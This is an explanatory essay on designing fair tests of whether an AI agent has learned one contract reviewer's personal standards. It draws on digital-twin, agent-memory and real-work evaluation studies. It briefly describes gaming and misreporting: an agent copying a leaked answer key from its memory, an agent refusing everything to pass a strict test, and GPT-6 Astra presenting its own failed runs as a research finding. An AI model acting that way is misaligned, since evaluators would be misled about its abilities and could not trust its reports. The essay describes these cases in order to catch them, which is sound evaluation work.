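| New case | A hosting agreement from an unfamiliar supplier, for a familiar client | Usual verdicts on hosting agreements, and what this client tends to accept |
| New client | A hosting agreement for a hospital, when all past clients were retailers | Usual verdicts on hosting agreements |
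| New document type | An office lease | The routine of looking for faults and choosing one of three verdicts |
| New activity | Choosing between three suppliers' offers before there is a contract | Only the standards |

The definition above counts only a new document type or a new activity as a new kind of task. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett ten questions on themes he had written about for decades, so the questions were new cases rather than a new kind of task.

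The employer can check that leases are absent by searching every carrier for words such as "tenant" and "landlord". The base model's training data will still have included a lot about leases and the usual objections to them, so the employer also needs to run the model without the archive.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

The largest experiments of this kind concern survey respondents. They use digital twins, which are language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions over several weeks. They built each twin from the person's answers about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, then tested it on 88 held-out questions from experiments on biases in judgment and a study of purchase decisions. They repeated those 88 questions in the final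 round of the survey to measure how consistently people answered them.

On a yes-or-no question, an answer scored 1 if it matched the person's and 0 if it didn't. On a scale, it lost points in proportion to its distance from the person's answer, so a 6 instead of a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 71.72 per cent. When people answered the same questions again, their accuracy in matching their own earlier answers was 81.72 per cent, so the twins seemed to be 88 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

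Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. These had 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The researchers also tried models that knew less about each person, and calculated the correlation between human and model answers separately for each outcome:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
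|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation was about 0.2, so the twins could barely predict which people would give higher answers than others. Giving a twin hundreds of the person's own answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving it no information about the person, and by no significant amount over giving it the person's age, sex, party and other demographics.

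### Why the two results look so different

The twins' accuracy was much the same in both experiments, but 72 per cent sounds like a success and a correlation of 0.2 sounds like a failure. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain this by splitting each person's answer to a question into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from it

Someone who predicts the average answer for everybody knows nothing about any individual but will still be close to most people on most questions. Ahn and colleagues scored this prediction against the models in four sets of data, taking care to leave each person's own answer out of the average:

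| Data | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Survey on the 2016 US election | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Social science experiments held out of training | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The average answer scored highest every time. (The first row differs slightly from the original 71.72 because Ahn and colleagues had to reconstruct the score.) A method can therefore get a good accuracy score without using any information about the person. The correlation in the new studies doesn't have this weakness, because within a single question the average is the same for everyone and can't help a model tell people apart.

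The researchers compared the two experiments on one score. They subtracted the average human answer from both the people's answers and the model's, then squared the correlation between the results. This gives the share of variation in people's deviations from the average that the model's predictions account for. It was 5.28 per cent in Twin-2K-500 and 4.44 per cent in the new studies. So most of the apparent contrast came from the scoring, and the twins were already poor at predicting individual differences in the first experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the twins ran on different versions of GPT-4.1 and only some of the questions suited this analysis.

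Agreement with the contract reviewer can mislead in the same way if an agent could score high just by judging as a typical reviewer would.

The twins' predictions did contain some information specific to each person, though. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the 4.44 per cent fell to at most 0.036 per cent in 10,000 random reassignments. This rules out the association being an artefact of the questions. But about half of it probably came from stereotypes, since a model given only the demographic facts reached 2.19 per cent.

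### What a leaked answer could add

A deviation may reflect a settled view or a careless answer that day. In Twin-2K-500, the same people answered the same questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation in deviations was stable. They attributed 38.8 per cent of it to noise. Another 6.4 per cent was a general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, as when a reviewer is stricter than colleagues about everything. The remaining 54.8 per cent was stable but specific to the question, as when a reviewer tolerates automatic renewal but won't accept foreign governing law. The researchers call this the person-by-item signal, and it is the closest thing in the survey data to a personal standard.

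The twins recovered about 10 per cent of the person-by-item signal. The people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. (An earlier answer doesn't recover all of it because the earlier answer contains noise too.)

This gap gives an idea of how much a leak could raise an agent's score. A leaked verdict gives the agent the person's earlier answer to the same question. A twin that found the old answers in its memory and repeated them would go from 10 to 58 per cent without understanding the person any better, and this would look like a great advance in imitating individuals. On the next question the person had never answered, the twin would do no better than before.

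The advantage is even larger in a contaminated test. Ahn and colleagues compared people's earlier answers with their later ones, which didn't always match. When a held-out contract leaks into the agent's memory, the stored verdict is the same as the answer key, so an agent that copies it can't be wrong. On the accuracy scale, the twins scored about 73 and people answering again scored about 82, while copying the key would score 100.

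The exact figures won't carry over to contracts. A professional's verdicts may be more consistent than survey answers, and the archive contains explanations, which the twins mostly lacked. A leak also helps the agent only on the cases that leaked.

### The twins did better on related questions

The 10 per cent is an average over very different questions. On ten questions about the person's own support for policies, the twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 others, outside the policy task, they recovered less than 1 per cent, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. This is probably because the twins had each person's party and political ideology but little information relevant to, say, a puzzle about probabilities. Ahn and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether the information was missing or the model failed to use it.

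Some evidence suggests that the twins failed to use information in the personal records. The researchers fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the same records, and it accounted for 15.35 per cent of the variation in deviations in Twin-2K-500, nearly three times the twins' share. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each test question, but its result still shows that the records contained more information than the twins extracted.

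*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested twins of 500 people from a long-running German household panel on 183 held-out questions from the same panel. The best version reached an average correlation of 0.590, against about 0.2 in the 19 new studies. The panel asks each person more than 900 questions about subjects such as work, family and household equipment, so many held-out questions were probably closely related to ones whose answers the twin had been given. The novelty of the questions can't explain the whole difference, because the models and the people also differed, and someone's circumstances may be easier to infer than their reaction to an unfamiliar experiment. Still, an agent tested only on cases from the archive it was built from may score higher than it would on new kinds of tasks.

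For the contract reviewer, this suggests choosing new tasks to which an old standard clearly applies. The repair clause in the lease is suitable because the archive explains why the reviewer objects to unlimited costs. A clause about office pets would only test how well the agent guesses.

### After fine-tuning

In the two cases that Ahn and colleagues could check, training a model on people's answers taught it less about individuals than putting the answers in its prompt. Fine-tuning lowered the recovered person-by-item signal from 4.31% to 1.71% of all variation in deviations in the new studies, and from 5.67% to 0.52% in Twin-2K-500. In the new studies, the fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as real people's, which the original model's had not, but they matched the particular people being simulated less well.

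Another comparison is closer to the problem of contamination. Ahn and colleagues took a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments and tested it on those and on 40 experiments it had not seen:

| Model | Experiments used in training | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred answers | 3.65% | 1.83% |
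| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned on them | 1.50% | 1.77% |

The percentages are again the share of the variation in deviations that the model accounts for. The untuned model did about equally well on both sets, so the new experiments weren't harder. The fine-tuned models had learned a good deal about the experiments they trained on, but almost none of it helped with others. They may have recalled some particular answers. They may also have learned how certain kinds of people answer those questions, which is legitimate learning but doesn't transfer either.

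In each of these experiments, one model learned from many people's answers. An adapter trained on a single reviewer's explanations might transfer better, but the employer shouldn't assume so from its score on familiar contracts.

### Agent memory on old and new tasks

A March 2026 study of agents suggests a milder version of the same pattern. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, had an agent do everyday chores in AppWorld and used a language model to turn its logs into short tips, such as checking that a payment method exists before trying to pay. The software removed details specific to one task before it stored the tips. The agent then did new tasks with the tips, and also repeated the tasks that the tips came from, which were in two sets:

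| Tasks | Success without tips | Success with tips | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 69.6% | 73.2% | 3.6 | 12% |
| Source of the tips, training set | 86.7% | 91.1% | 4.4 | 33% |
| Source of the tips, development set | 77.2% | 89.5% | 12.3 | 54% |

The agent already succeeded on most of the training set, so it had less room to improve there than on new tasks. This makes its gain on the training set seem hardly larger than its gain on new tasks. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the failures that were left to fix.

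The tips also prevented a larger share of failures on the tasks they came from under a stricter score, which requires the agent to complete every variant of a task. They cut failures by 29 per cent on new tasks, 37 per cent on the training set and 50 per cent on the development set. The gains in points were more mixed, at 14.3, 10.0 and 26.3 respectively.

This is good evidence that some of what an agent learns from experience carries over to new tasks. It also shows how misleading a test on the source tasks would be, even when the memory contains no answers. The new tasks were the same general kind of chore as the source tasks, so they are like a new hosting agreement rather than a lease. The tips could also do harm. When the software took tips from only the three most similar past tasks, its success rate on new tasks was 66.7 per cent, lower than with no memory.

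### Choosing tasks for a fresh test

The employer first needs tasks on which the reviewer departs from common practice, because an agent may pass other tasks without the archive. In *mimeo*'s judgment scenarios, agents passed without an expert's file.

To find cases that depend on the reviewer's own standards, someone other than the reviewer could collect 80 leases or lease extracts, each with a disputed point. The reviewer and three other lawyers judge them separately, and the agent judges each one five times without the archive of the reviewer's past work. The employer then looks for cases where the reviewer disagrees with the other lawyers and the agent usually doesn't reach the reviewer's verdict.

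An unusual verdict may be a settled view or a slip, so selecting unusual verdicts will collect a disproportionate number of slips. The problem would be serious if noise caused over a third of the variation in deviations, as it did in the survey. The reviewer should therefore judge the selected cases again a month later, and the employer should keep only those where the verdict stays the same.

The test also needs cases on which the reviewer agrees with everyone else. If the reviewer is unusually strict on every selected case, an agent that refuses everything will get full marks. And because the employer picked the cases for their difficulty, the score doesn't measure how often the agent would agree with the reviewer on ordinary work.

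The reviewer must decide each case and write down the reasons before seeing the agent's output, because a fluent draft can easily persuade someone that they would have said the same. The new verdicts must stay out of every carrier, including the folder where the reviewer normally saves notes, since an overnight update could add them to the agent's memory.

### Comparing agents with different archives

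*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for the comparison. It tests whether personal agents improve by using what they stored in earlier sessions. An agent learns something in one session, such as a preference or a procedure. The software then clears the conversation, and a later session requires the agent to use what it learned without a reminder in the prompt. Each later task runs twice, once with the stored material and once without it, while the model, tools, instructions and grading stay the same.

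Some researchers add controls in which the stored material is absent, irrelevant, out of date or of the wrong type. They count a gain as evidence of learning only if it is larger than these controls can explain, and they check the logs to see whether the agent saved and retrieved the material. Two of their agents had the same average gain, 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there was clearer evidence that one of them had used its memory as intended.

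Their results also suggest testing hardest whether the agent can reuse a procedure. With four Chinese models, stored experience raised scores by 0.23 to 0.33 on tasks that required looking up a stated fact or preference, but by only 0.03 to 0.12 on tasks that required reusing a multi-step procedure. An agent that can repeat the reviewer's rule about liability may not be able to examine a document the way the reviewer does.

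Suppose the employer has 40 suitable lease cases and runs the same agent with three different archives:

| Archive available to the agent | Verdicts matching the reviewer's |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 40 |
| A colleague's | 17 of 40 |
| The reviewer's | 26 of 40 |

The reviewer's archive adds 11 matches. If it turned 14 mismatches into matches and 3 matches into mismatches, the gain is 27.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Swapping in the colleague's archive is a control, like reassigning the twins' predictions. It adds only 2 matches, which suggests that the benefit comes from this reviewer's work rather than from having any reviews to read. The swap can understate what is personal to the reviewer, because colleagues tend to pick up each other's standards.

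The agent's reasons in the 14 corrected cases help show whether it applied the reviewer's standard. It probably did if it objects to the repair clause because the company can't budget for unlimited costs. If it simply objects to more clauses than before, it has learned only that the reviewer is strict.

### Grading work that has no single right answer

Verdicts are easy to count, but a new activity may produce a letter, a draft clause or a recommendation, which somebody has to judge against the reviewer's standards. The grader shouldn't know which agent wrote each output, so the employer can put the three agents' outputs into the same format, remove the labels and shuffle them. The reviewer is the obvious grader but would recognise their own work, so it is better to exclude that work from the grading and use it only to write the marking criteria in advance.

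In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the AI research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. When graded by hand, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model meets a particular employer's requirements.

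Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the method in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an earlier round. They marked each output against a list of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, which still counts as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work. The researchers also dropped a simple chart-making task after one model could do it acceptably most of the time, and an employer should drop such tasks from a test of personal standards too.

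These results are evidence about learned standards only if the models had Epoch's past work to learn from, which they did for at least one task. To design a graphic, they received many examples of Epoch's style, but Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. Their summary doesn't specify what past work was available for the other tasks. Epoch also publishes much of its work, so the models may have read some of it in training.

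If a model passed, someone would need to check whether the new chart resembled an old one, because the model could have copied it. A failure doesn't need this check, since past outputs can't explain it. An employer who adopts this method should record which past outputs the agent could access for each task.

Epoch's standard is also an organisation's rather than one person's, and much of it is basic research competence. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Any research group would reject that. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test closer to one person's standards. The researcher Anson Ho had agents attempt his own regular tasks and judged the results, and the agents failed every task. Ho knew he was judging an AI's work, which is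 reasonable for a first look but could have made him harsher or more lenient than he would be with a colleague.

### When the person has no settled standard

A reviewer who has never handled a lease may not know what they think about leases. If the agent's judgment of a lease differs from theirs, the agent may have failed to learn their standard, or they may not have had one. This is a serious objection to tests on new kinds of tasks, and it gets stronger as the tasks become less like the person's past work.

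The survey evidence partly answers it. Few people have a considered opinion on the questions in those bias experiments, yet most of the variation in participants' deviations was stable when they answered again about four weeks later. People can evidently answer unfamiliar questions in a consistent and personal way. But some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, and a professional decision about an unfamiliar document requires more thought than choosing a point on a scale.

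The employer can measure the reviewer's consistency on leases by having them judge the same lease cases again after a month, which gives a separate retest ceiling for leases. Suppose the reviewer agrees with their own earlier verdict on 90 per cent of hosting agreements but only 60 per cent of leases. An agent that matches 55 per cent of the lease verdicts is then doing about as well as anyone could expect. If the employer keeps only the cases where the reviewer's two verdicts agree, it should also report how many it dropped, because having to drop half of them would mean that the reviewer's standards don't cover leases very well.

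A reviewer who gives consistent verdicts may still be following a rule they made up on seeing the first lease, which the agent couldn't have learned from the archive. The reviewer's written reasons help distinguish such a rule from an older standard. "We never accept a cost without a limit" is an old standard applied to a new document, whereas "I don't like the look of this landlord" isn't. The reviewer's standards may also have changed since the archive ended, in which case the agent could be applying the old ones correctly.

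Comparing the agent with a human is probably the best check. The employer can give the archive to a competent lawyer who doesn't know the reviewer, allow a day or two for reading, and ask the lawyer to predict the reviewer's verdicts on the leases. If the lawyer gets 30 of the 40 right and the agent gets 18, the archive contained standards that the agent didn't learn or couldn't apply. If the lawyer also gets about 18, the agent's failure isn't evidence against it, because the archive may not have determined the answers.

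The agent may also fail because it misread the lease, even though it knows the reviewer's standard. Before the test, the employer can ask it factual questions about each document, such as who pays for repairs and whether there is a limit. If the agent answers incorrectly, it has misread the document, and the employer should count that case separately.
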